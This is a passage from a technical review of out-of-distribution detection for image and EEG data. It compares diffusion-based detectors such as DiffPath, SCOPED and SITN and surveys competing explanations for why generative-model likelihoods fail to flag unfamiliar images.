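$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

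Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The model then removes the noise, and the detector compares the result with $x_0$ using a perceptual measure. The noise level has to be intermediate, because with very little noise the model restores almost any image, and with too much it generates a new picture even if the original resembled the training data.

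The AUROC of 0.390 on SVHN means that the CIFAR-10 model usually restores house numbers better than CIFAR-10 images. The same reversal occurs with likelihood, and the cause is probably similar, since a smooth image is easy to separate from noise whatever it shows.

LMD instead masks part of the image and has the model fill the gap, and it needs so much computation because it repeats this several times. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it detects SVHN almost perfectly but does little better than chance on faces. With a model trained on CelebA, it detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.989 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.979. A model trained only on faces presumably fills the gap with part of a face. CIFAR-10 is much more varied, so a model trained on it may have learned to continue whatever surrounds the gap, which would let it fill gaps in most CIFAR-100 images too.

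Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a much stronger generator, a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet and tested at 256 × 256 resolution. They used its denoising loss to detect images from two other datasets. The loss worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on Describable Textures, a set of patterns such as stripes. When they added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately although it had never trained on them. Closeness in meaning cannot explain why the textures were harder to detect, because ImageNet contains many animals and plants, which should have made iNaturalist the harder set.

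The Diffusion Transformer adds and removes noise in a compressed code that an autoencoder produces from the image, rather than in the pixels themselves. This code is much shorter than the list of pixel values, but it still contains a lot of visual detail because the autoencoder must be able to rebuild the picture from it. Compressing the image is evidently not enough to make the loss depend on content.

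Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10. The models with the worst likelihoods were poor detectors, but beyond some point the AUROC fell as the likelihood improved.

### The path from an image to noise

The deterministic version of diffusion moves an image along a smooth path until it becomes Gaussian noise. With suitable rescaling of the image $x_t$ and the noise level, written $\bar x_t$ and $\gamma_t$, the path follows

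$$\frac{d\bar x_t}{d\gamma_t} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t),$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The size of $\epsilon_\theta$ is thus the speed of the path, and its rate of change describes how the path bends. MSMA measures only the size, at a few separate noise levels. DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues introduced, uses both.

DiffPath follows the path in ten steps and records $\epsilon_\theta$ and its change from one step to the next. For each quantity, it sums the values, their squares and their cubes over all pixels and steps, which gives six numbers per image. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to these numbers for the ID training images and flags a new image if its numbers are improbable under the mixture.

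Heng and colleagues motivate the method with Gaussian data that has mean $a$ and variance 1 in every dimension. With a constant noise schedule, the path's velocity at time $t$ is $-a e^{-t}$, so its speed and the size of its second derivative are both $\lVert a\rVert e^{-t}$. Both values depend only on how far the mean is from the origin, so two Gaussians with means $a$ and $-a$ give the same values however far apart they are. This contradicts the paper's argument that the values should differ more as two distributions move apart.

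This happens with real images as well. A simpler version of DiffPath, which uses only the squared changes, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 when the OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs with the sign of every pixel value reversed. The full version also uses sums and cubes, which preserve sign, and had an AUROC of 0.994. Its six sums still do not record where in the image each value occurs, although the arrangement of the pixels can affect them through the network's estimates.

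Unlike the first four detectors in the table, DiffPath and SCOPED do not need a model trained on the ID data. Their figures come from diffusion models trained on CelebA. Changing only the diffusion model's training set can therefore show how much DiffPath gains from training on CIFAR-10.

| Diffusion model trained on | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA |
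|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.604 | 0.939 | 0.484 |
| CelebA | 0.590 | 0.910 | 0.897 |
| ImageNet | 0.580 | 0.856 | 0.502 |
| SVHN | 0.579 | 0.742 | 0.482 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.426 |

With a diffusion model trained only on house numbers, DiffPath distinguishes CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 nearly as well as with one trained on CIFAR-10. The small difference it detects between the two datasets therefore hardly depends on the model having learned what CIFAR-10 images show. By contrast, DiffPath scores well on faces only when the diffusion model was trained on faces.

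Heng and colleagues also found that careless resizing can produce an excellent score. Their ImageNet model takes 64 × 64 pixel images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA images have to be reduced. With this difference, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999. When they reduced the faces to 32 × 32 before enlarging both sets, it fell to 0.502.

Two further tests of DiffPath on near-OOD data gave opposite results. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its average AUROC over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet was 0.607, while four classifier-based detectors scored between 0.783 and 0.907. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the ID data and SSB-Hard and NINCO as the OOD data, DiffPath averaged 0.845 and beat all four, the best of which reached 0.818. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers do better on near cases because they learn fine distinctions between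 classes, but that does not explain the second result. Another possible explanation is that their diffusion model had trained on ImageNet, but training on the ID data made almost no difference for CIFAR-10. An average over two OOD sets also cannot show whether the detector responded to unfamiliar objects or to differences in how the photographs were collected and processed. The 0.845 is the best evidence that a pixel-level diffusion model can detect near-OOD data, but it needs a follow-up with tighter controls.

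### The SCOPED ratio

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, replaced the path with measurements at one or two noise levels. Their detector uses the score $s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$, the slope of the log-density, which a diffusion model provides as $-\epsilon_\theta/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. It divides the squared length of the slope by the curvature:

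$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert s(x)\rVert^2}{\kappa(x)}, \qquad \kappa(x) = -\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \log p(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from $p$. In one dimension, $(\log p)'' = p''/p - \big((\log p)'\big)^2$. Averaging over $p$ turns the first term into $\int p''\,dx$, which is zero because the slope of $p$ vanishes at both ends. The average of $-(\log p)''$ therefore equals the average squared slope of $\log p$, and summing over dimensions gives $\mathbb{E}[\kappa] = \mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$.

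For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, $s(x) = -x/\sigma^2$ and $\kappa = d/\sigma^2$, so

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d\sigma^2}.$$

Nearly all samples lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, so their $T$ is close to 1, whereas $T = 0$ at the origin itself. With $d = 3{,}072$, the standard deviation of $T$ is only $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 0.026.

In this example, however, the ratio $T$ contains the same information as the likelihood, since $\log p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \tfrac{d}{2}T(x)$. Flagging values of $T$ far from 1 is therefore equivalent to a two-sided likelihood test. For other distributions, $T$ and the likelihood can differ, but $T$ need not be near 1 for every typical sample. The derivation concerns only averages over the model's own distribution, and the diffusion model in these experiments was trained on faces, not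 CIFAR-10.

SCOPED therefore compares each value of $T$ with the values for ID images. For a new image, it works as follows:

1. Add noise at step 1, which leaves fine detail intact, and separately at step 300, which leaves about 95% of the signal.
2. At each step, run the network once to get $s$ and estimate $\kappa$ from the change in $s$ along one random direction.
3. Compute $T$ and look up how rare it is under a smooth density fitted to the ID values for that step.
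4. Use the rarer of the two results as the score.

Barkley and colleagues also multiply $T$ by $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the sign of the sum of the components of $s$. They reason that squaring the slope discards its direction while the curvature keeps its sign, but the derivation above already fixes the sign of the ratio. Their own tests show how much the results depend on this choice. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

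| Noise steps | With the sign factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.550 | 0.543 |
| 1 and 200 | 0.812 | 0.408 |
| 1 and 300 (default) | 0.468 | 0.863 |
| 1 and 400 | 0.470 | 0.861 |
| 1 and 500 | 0.483 | 0.699 |

Two of these settings exceed 0.86, more than any other diffusion detector here and slightly more than Du and colleagues' energy-based model. But someone with only CIFAR-10 images could not know which settings to choose. The default, set by a rule that uses only ID data, does worse than guessing. Dropping the sign factor at the default steps also lowers the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602, so the best setting for CIFAR-100 does badly elsewhere. The two CIFAR datasets may really differ in these measurements, but nothing in the derivation connects that difference to the objects in the images. Barkley and colleagues later applied the same ratio to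 an encoder's features instead of pixels.

### Testing the noise itself

DiffPath relies on a diffusion model turning even unfamiliar images into nearly Gaussian noise. In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues introduced Signal in the Noise (SITN), a detector based on the opposite idea, that unfamiliar images leave traces in the noise. SITN runs a continuous flow backwards from the image to a list $z$ of 3,072 values. If the flow is accurate and the image is ID, these values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

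SITN checks two properties of $z$. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the values depart from the normal bell curve, regardless of their order. The second statistic measures patterns among the values by splitting $z$ into waves, as in the Fourier transform, and dividing the standard deviation of the waves' power by its mean. This ratio is 1 for pure noise and larger if a few waves dominate. SITN ranks each statistic against those of held-out ID images and uses the higher rank as its score. The user can set the false alarm rate in advance from ID images alone.

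With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, SITN had an AUROC of 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA, while DoSE with the same flow had 0.802 and 0.432. Bomatter and colleagues report no test on CIFAR-100. The SVHN score is weak evidence that SITN recognises content, because Wang and colleagues' white-noise test did as well with a plain Gaussian.

SITN also responds strongly to changes that don't alter what an image shows. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, and SITN detected the damaged images with an average AUROC of 0.85 (0.97 for JPEG compression), compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. Large plain backgrounds leave visible patches in the noise even for undamaged CIFAR-10 images, so SITN sometimes flags those too.

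Even a perfect flow would not guarantee that SITN detects new classes. It would map any set of images that CIFAR-10 almost never produces to a region of noise with almost no probability, but such a region can still contain only ordinary-looking noise. For example, a tiny ball around a typical $z$ has almost no probability, yet every point in it has nearly the same two statistics as $z$. If the flow mapped fox images into such a region, SITN would accept them.

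In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tried the same detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They trained a flow on two-second recordings from 19 channels, each containing 3,800 values, and then altered held-out recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital. No recording showed an unfamiliar medical condition, so this is not a near-OOD test with new classes, and the mildest alterations are the closest equivalent. The table gives AUROCs for the mildest alterations, and its first column shows the best of four classifier-based detectors.

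| Alteration | Best classifier-based | Likelihood | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.533 | 0.369 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.607 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz reduced | 0.503 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.822 |

The likelihood is higher for smooth signals here as well. When Bomatter and Gouk filtered out more of the high frequencies, starting at 15 Hz, the likelihood's AUROC fell to 0.016.

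The classifier-based detectors were close to chance, whereas detectors of this kind had easily beaten DiffPath on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets. The kind of shift probably explains the difference. Swapping channels or changing the sampling rate alters the signal but not the patient's condition, and a model of the raw signal is well suited to detecting such changes. Detecting them can also be useful in practice. A classifier that labelled recordings as normal or abnormal was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered recordings, but only 67.5% when half of them had the wrong sampling rate (200 Hz). Rejecting the recordings that SITN flagged brought the classifier's accuracy back to 80.7%, while rejecting the classifier's least confident predictions raised it only to 69.3%.

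## The dispute over why likelihood fails

Pixel models trained on CIFAR-10 usually give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, and they give CIFAR-100 images about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. Some researchers think the models estimate the density of the data badly. Others think that thresholding the density would be wrong even if the estimate were perfect. Most of the argument is about the house-number result, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the problem only as OOD data receiving the higher likelihood. A correct explanation of that result may not explain why the models also fail on CIFAR-100.

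### Dense regions with little probability

The toy Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin but practically never produces a sample there. According to the typicality explanation, images of house numbers might likewise lie in a part of the CIFAR-10 distribution that is very dense but so small that it holds almost no probability. Their high likelihoods would then be correct, and the mistake would be to expect familiar images to have the highest density. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) still gives this explanation.

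Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of which samples to count as in-distribution. They consider a long string of digits, each of which is 1 with probability 75% and otherwise 0. With 100 digits, a typical string contains about 75 ones. The string of 100 ones is not typical, although it is $3^{25}$ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any single string with exactly 75 ones. Replacing one of those 75-ones strings in the typical set with the string of 100 ones gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, even though it now contains an odd string in place of an ordinary-looking one.

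Most people would still be suspicious of 100 ones in a row, perhaps because a broken sensor could easily produce them. But that is a guess about what else could have produced the string, and the distribution of ordinary strings contains no information about other sources.

Li and colleagues point out that typicality also depends on the statistic used. Samples from the toy Gaussian lie about 55.4 from the origin, and their coordinates average close to zero. The origin is therefore atypical in distance but typical in average. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical distance of exactly $\sqrt{3072}$, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

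Real images can also pass a typicality test despite being out of distribution. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) measured the length of the latent vector $z$ that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 produces for each image. The lengths were close to the theoretical value of 55.4 for both CIFAR-10 test images and images of house numbers. A typicality test on $z$ therefore accepts house numbers, whereas the test on the full likelihood rejects most of them. Osada and colleagues think the match is a coincidence. In all five flow architectures they tested, simpler images landed in denser parts of the latent space. They suggest that house numbers would land far outside the typical shell if their simplicity didn't bring them back onto it.

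None of this helps detect CIFAR-100 images. Their likelihoods are not unusually high, and the typicality test barely detects them, so typicality at most explains the reversal.

### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues think that likelihood fails because the models estimate the density wrongly. The typicality explanation requires house numbers to be in the set of images that the CIFAR-10 distribution can produce (its support). They find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, even with infinitely many attempts. If the supports of the two distributions do not overlap, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every house number and positive at every CIFAR-10 image. Bishop's rule would then have an AUROC of 1 with the true density, so any failure must come from the model. They concede that nobody can test the assumption that the supports do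 not overlap.

A tiny modeling error can give OOD images higher likelihood than ID images. Suppose the ID source produces a million different images with equal probability, and there are 10,000 possible OOD images. If a model moves 1% of its probability from the ID images to the OOD images and spreads it evenly, each OOD image has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each ID image. The model still generates ID images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them falls by only about 0.01 nats. Images of house numbers may fit this pattern because they tend to be smooth, and far fewer pixel combinations give a smooth image than a textured one.

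CIFAR-100 is probably at least as varied as CIFAR-10. With a million possible OOD images, the model would have to move half of its probability to them to make the two groups equally probable, and half of its samples would then be OOD. But in practice new classes can go undetected without being equally probable. If a model makes every image of a new class a million times less probable than a familiar image with similar texture, the difference is only 20 bits, which is far too small to show against the variation that texture causes. If the new class is about as varied as the familiar images, the model generates it roughly once in a million samples, yet the model's likelihood cannot be used to detect the class.

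Misestimation can therefore explain the overlap as well as the reversal. But the assumption of separate supports is less certain for near classes, because some 32-pixel images of foxes could pass for images of dogs.

Maximum-likelihood training encourages such errors because giving zero probability to a training image makes the loss infinite, while wasting some probability on other images raises it very little. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to reject house numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a PixelCNN++ similarly learned to give particular OOD images a low density, and its likelihood on the ID data could remain high.

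### Simple images in thin regions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap. They explain how a model can give house numbers a high density and still never generate one. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first is a thin sheet, with a spread of $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller spread of $\varepsilon$ in the third. The second, which stands for the OOD data, is a thread with a spread of $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. If the thread holds a fraction $\delta$ of the probability, the peak densities have the ratio

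$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and stay in the dense region. It is two on the sheet and one on the thread. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images lie on regions of lower dimension, where density can be high even though the region holds very little probability. This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers could not give CIFAR-10 images a high density without also giving them a lot of probability, and it would then generate them. The argument does not explain why the dense thread falls on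 house numbers in particular, so Kamkari and colleagues rely on the flows' bias towards local pixel patterns to explain that.

Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its local dimension are both high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to $z$ noticeably changes the image. Diffusion models need a different estimate, based on the directions in which the network pushes slightly noisy copies of the image. In both cases, they set the cutoff for "noticeably" using only the training data. The table gives AUROCs.

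| ID data, OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.504 |

The combined test detects the house-number images almost perfectly but barely improves detection on the near pairs. Even these small gains are overstated. The test has two thresholds, so many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate. The AUROC here uses the pair that catches the most OOD images at each rate, and choosing that pair requires CIFAR-100 images.

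Kamkari and colleagues reject the idea that poor fit is to blame. They replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with images generated by the flow itself, for which the flow is by definition a perfect model. The flow still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.014. The typicality explanation is therefore right about trained models, which have dense regions that they almost never sample. Zhang and colleagues dispute the further claim that the true CIFAR-10 distribution has a dense region at house numbers, which this experiment does not establish.

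Another of their findings actually supports the misestimation explanation. Generated images almost always had lower likelihoods than real images from the training distribution, whereas a model that matched its data would give both the same range of likelihoods. Their CIFAR-10 diffusion model even gave CIFAR-100 photographs a higher likelihood than its own samples in 88% of pairs.

A related explanation uses entropy instead of dimension. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) apply Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula for the likelihood gap to a perfect model. Such a model gives the other dataset a higher average likelihood than the ID data only if that dataset's entropy is lower by more than its divergence from the ID data. If CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have about the same entropy, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would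 give CIFAR-10 the higher average likelihood whenever the two distributions differ, and the gap would be infinite if CIFAR-100 lay outside the support of CIFAR-10. The near-zero gap in real models therefore points to errors in the models.

Kim and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, the reversal can become larger as the number of dimensions increases. They reduced images to fewer independent components and trained RealNVP on those components. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. Dropping components probably also removes fine texture, so the smaller number of dimensions may not be the only cause of the rise.

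### Density is half of a ratio

Li and colleagues argue that $p(x)$ is the wrong quantity even if a model estimates it perfectly. A detector should rank images by the probability that they are OOD. By Bayes' rule, that ranking follows the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the ID data. Knowing the denominator does not determine the ratio.

In their one-dimensional example, the ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$, and it flags values of low density, which are those far from $\mu$. A random OOD value $y$ gets a more suspicious score than a random ID value $x$ if $(y-\mu)^2 > (x-\mu)^2$, or equivalently if

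$$(y - x)(y + x - 2\mu) > 0.$$

The two factors are independent Gaussians with variance 2 and means $2$ and $2 - 2\mu$. The AUROC is the chance that they have the same sign:

$$\Phi(\sqrt 2)\,\Phi\big(\sqrt 2(1-\mu)\big) + \big[1-\Phi(\sqrt 2)\big]\big[1-\Phi\big(\sqrt 2(1-\mu)\big)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| Model mean $\mu$ | Loss of fit on ID data (nats) | AUROC |
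|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −10 | 50 | 0.921 |

The correct model is not the best detector here. Since $\log r(x) = 2x - 2$, the best ranking treats larger values as more suspicious, but the correct model also flags very low values, such as −3, which are rare in the ID data but even rarer in the OOD data. A model with its mean far to the left avoids this mistake, but it works only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the model with $\mu = -10$ would score 0.079, while the correct model would still score 0.855. A better fit therefore need not mean better detection, but someone who does not know where the OOD data lie has no reason to prefer a bad model.

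Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They treated a trained Glow as the true source, so its density was known exactly, and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

Li and colleagues also found a mismatch between fit and detection with near classes. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a classifier's features for ImageNet images, then gradually replaced the covariances with the identity matrix. The fit to the in-distribution data got steadily worse, while detection of new classes from ImageNet-21K improved.

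Density can still be a good score in practice. Kim and colleagues fitted a simple flow to 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. Its likelihood achieved an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detectors they tried, with an AUROC below 0.5 on only one dataset. They also warn that overlapping likelihoods may just mean that a task is hard, so a fair test compares likelihood with other detectors on the same data. Several classifier-based detectors do far better than likelihood on CIFAR-100, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain likelihood's poor performance there.

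The missing numerator applies to near and far cases alike, so it cannot be used to predict which will fail. If CIFAR-100 lies outside the support of CIFAR-10, a perfect $p(x)$ would be enough to detect it, so the overlap in their likelihoods must come from errors in the model.

### The same points in other coordinates

A density measures probability per unit of volume, so stretching or squeezing the space changes it. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates this with the points $x = 0.5$ and $x = 2$. Suppose $x$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, and let $y = \tanh x$, which keeps values in the same order but squeezes large ones together. The density of $y$ is the density of $x$ divided by the slope of the function, $1 - \tanh^2 x$.

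| Point | Density in $x$ | Slope | Density in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | 0.352 | 0.786 | 0.448 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.764 |

A density threshold would flag 2 before 0.5 in the original coordinates but 0.5 before 2 in the new ones, even though only the coordinates have changed.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that if a density is positive everywhere, an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points by density. Another can make the density uniform, so that neither a threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. They conclude that a density-based detector always relies on an assumption about the representation, usually an unstated one.

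One of their examples uses the exact density of single pixels. Most of the pixels are nearly black, and a few are white. The nearly black pixels are spread over many shades, so each shade has a density of only about 0.001, the same as white. One shade of dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A threshold between these two densities would flag the grey, which is hard to tell from black, and accept the white.

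Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can bring an image outside the support into it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, so the supports overlap. This is true, but the overlap makes little practical difference for a perfect model. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an OOD image differs from the nearest ID image by 0.1 at every pixel value. The OOD image's log-density is then lower by about $3{,}072 \times 0.1^2 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or 153,600 nats. To reverse the order, a change of coordinates would have to stretch the space around the two images by amounts that differ by a factor of $e^{50}$ in each of the 3,072 directions.

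Trained models are far more sensitive. Glow's log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 2,280 nats, so a factor of 2.1 in each of the 3,072 image dimensions would be enough to reverse it.

Järve and colleagues respond to these objections by extending Bishop's argument for uniform OOD data from a single threshold to the whole ranking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by $r(x)$ gives the highest detection rate at every false alarm rate, and therefore the highest AUROC. If $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is a constant $c$ wherever the ID data can occur, ranking by low density gives the same order as ranking by $r$.

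The proof does not contradict Le Lan and Dinh, because uniform data do not stay uniform when the coordinates change. If OOD values are uniform in $x$, their density in $y = \tanh x$ is $c/(1-y^2)$, which is about 11 times as high at $x = 2$ as at $x = 0.5$. The ID and OOD densities change by the same factor at each point, so their ratio and the best ranking are the same in both spaces. Thresholding the ID density alone gives that ranking only in the space where the OOD data are uniform.

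Järve and colleagues suspect that such a space always exists but leave the question open. Le Lan and Dinh's construction produces one for any OOD density that is positive throughout a convex region. However, the construction requires knowing the OOD density, which a detector does not have.

Images from near classes are not spread uniformly over pixel space. A uniform draw looks like static, whereas CIFAR-100 images have colours and textures similar to those of CIFAR-10 images. The proof requires only that images with the same ID density be equally probable under the OOD source, but even this condition fails. At almost any level of Glow's likelihood there are both frogs, which belong to CIFAR-10, and foxes, which do not, and the ratio of ID to OOD density differs greatly between them.

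Li and colleagues suggest modelling a coarser description of the image, $h(x)$, that keeps only the differences that matter for the task. They imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and each species is divided evenly among its breeds, a model that tracks breeds gives any dog a hundredth of the probability of any cat. A detector meant to flag other animals should ignore that difference, which it could do if $h$ recorded only "dog" or "cat". The right $h$ depends on what the user wants to count as OOD.

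Densities still depend on the choice of coordinates when coarser features replace pixels. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even if the features contain only relevant information, an invertible change to them can still change how inputs rank by density. When Järve and colleagues fit a density to a classifier's features instead of pixels, they are therefore also assuming that OOD data are spread more evenly in that feature space.

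## The same density model on pixels and on encoder features

If density models fail because they work on pixels, a model of the same kind should do better on an encoder's features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2020. They passed images from CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept the 1,792 features it computed for each image. They trained a RealNVP on the features of one dataset and used its likelihood to detect images from the other two. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of their RealNVP models trained on pixels.

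| ID data | OOD data | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

On features, the flow no longer gives SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half of the 3,072 in the pixels, so having fewer dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. But CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best-known failure of pixel models, is also the weakest result on features. Some corrections to the pixel likelihood do better on that pair; DoSE, for example, scores 0.973.

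The two flows also differ in architecture. The pixel version used convolutional networks and checkerboard masks, which exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The feature version used fully connected networks and split each feature vector in half, because features have no neighbours. Fully connected layers also helped Schirrmeister and colleagues' Glow detect digits from pixels, so part of the gain in the table may come from the architecture.

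Diffusion models show the same change. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025) trained one on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the features that a ResNet-18 classifier computes from the same images. Images of house numbers had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images under the pixel model but a lower likelihood under the feature model.

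All these pairs are far-OOD. Kirichenko and colleagues came closest to a near-OOD case with two tabular particle-physics datasets, which have 15 and 50 measurements per event. They trained a RealNVP on one class of event, treated the other class as OOD, and got AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88.

### A diffusion model of classifier features

Järve and colleagues tested the near pair in 2025. Their method has five steps:

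1. Run each training image through a ResNet-18 classifier, keep the 512 features from the layer before the class scores, and rescale them to mean zero and variance one.
2. Add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the feature list $z$, giving $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$ with $\alpha_t^2 = 1 - \sigma_t^2$. In a variational diffusion model, the noise schedule is itself learned. Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the logistic function of $\gamma(t)$, the output of a small network that can only increase with $t$.
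3. Train a fully connected network $\hat\epsilon$ to estimate the noise, by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t)\rVert^2$.
4. For a new image, start from its features and follow the probability-flow equation, the deterministic version of diffusion, until they become noise $z(T)$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \hat f(z,t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_t^2\,\gamma'(t)\left[z - \frac{\hat\epsilon(z,t)}{\sigma_t}\right].$$

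5. Compute the log-likelihood from the Gaussian density at the end of the path and the amount by which the path stretched or squeezed the space around it:

$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot \hat f(z(t),t)\,dt.$$

The detector flags images whose features have a low likelihood.

The table compares the AUROCs with those of two pixel models from earlier work, Schirrmeister and colleagues' Glow and Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model. Järve and colleagues did not train their own model on pixels, so the diffusion model is the closer comparison of the two.

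| Density model | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Glow on pixels | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Diffusion model on pixels | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| Diffusion model on ResNet-18 features | 0.869 | 0.731 |

The feature results each come from one trained model, but the averages over three runs are nearly the same (0.865 and 0.731). With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the likelihoods of test images had fallen below those of training images, which Järve and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. That would make ID test images harder to tell from out-of-distribution ones and might explain part of the lower score.

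They also compared their likelihood with six leading detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark that use the same ResNet-18. The likelihood came fifth of the seven on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and sixth in the reverse direction. The next table gives AUROCs for three of those detectors and several density models, averaged over each benchmark's near sets. For each CIFAR dataset, the near sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they are SSB-Hard and NINCO.

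| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
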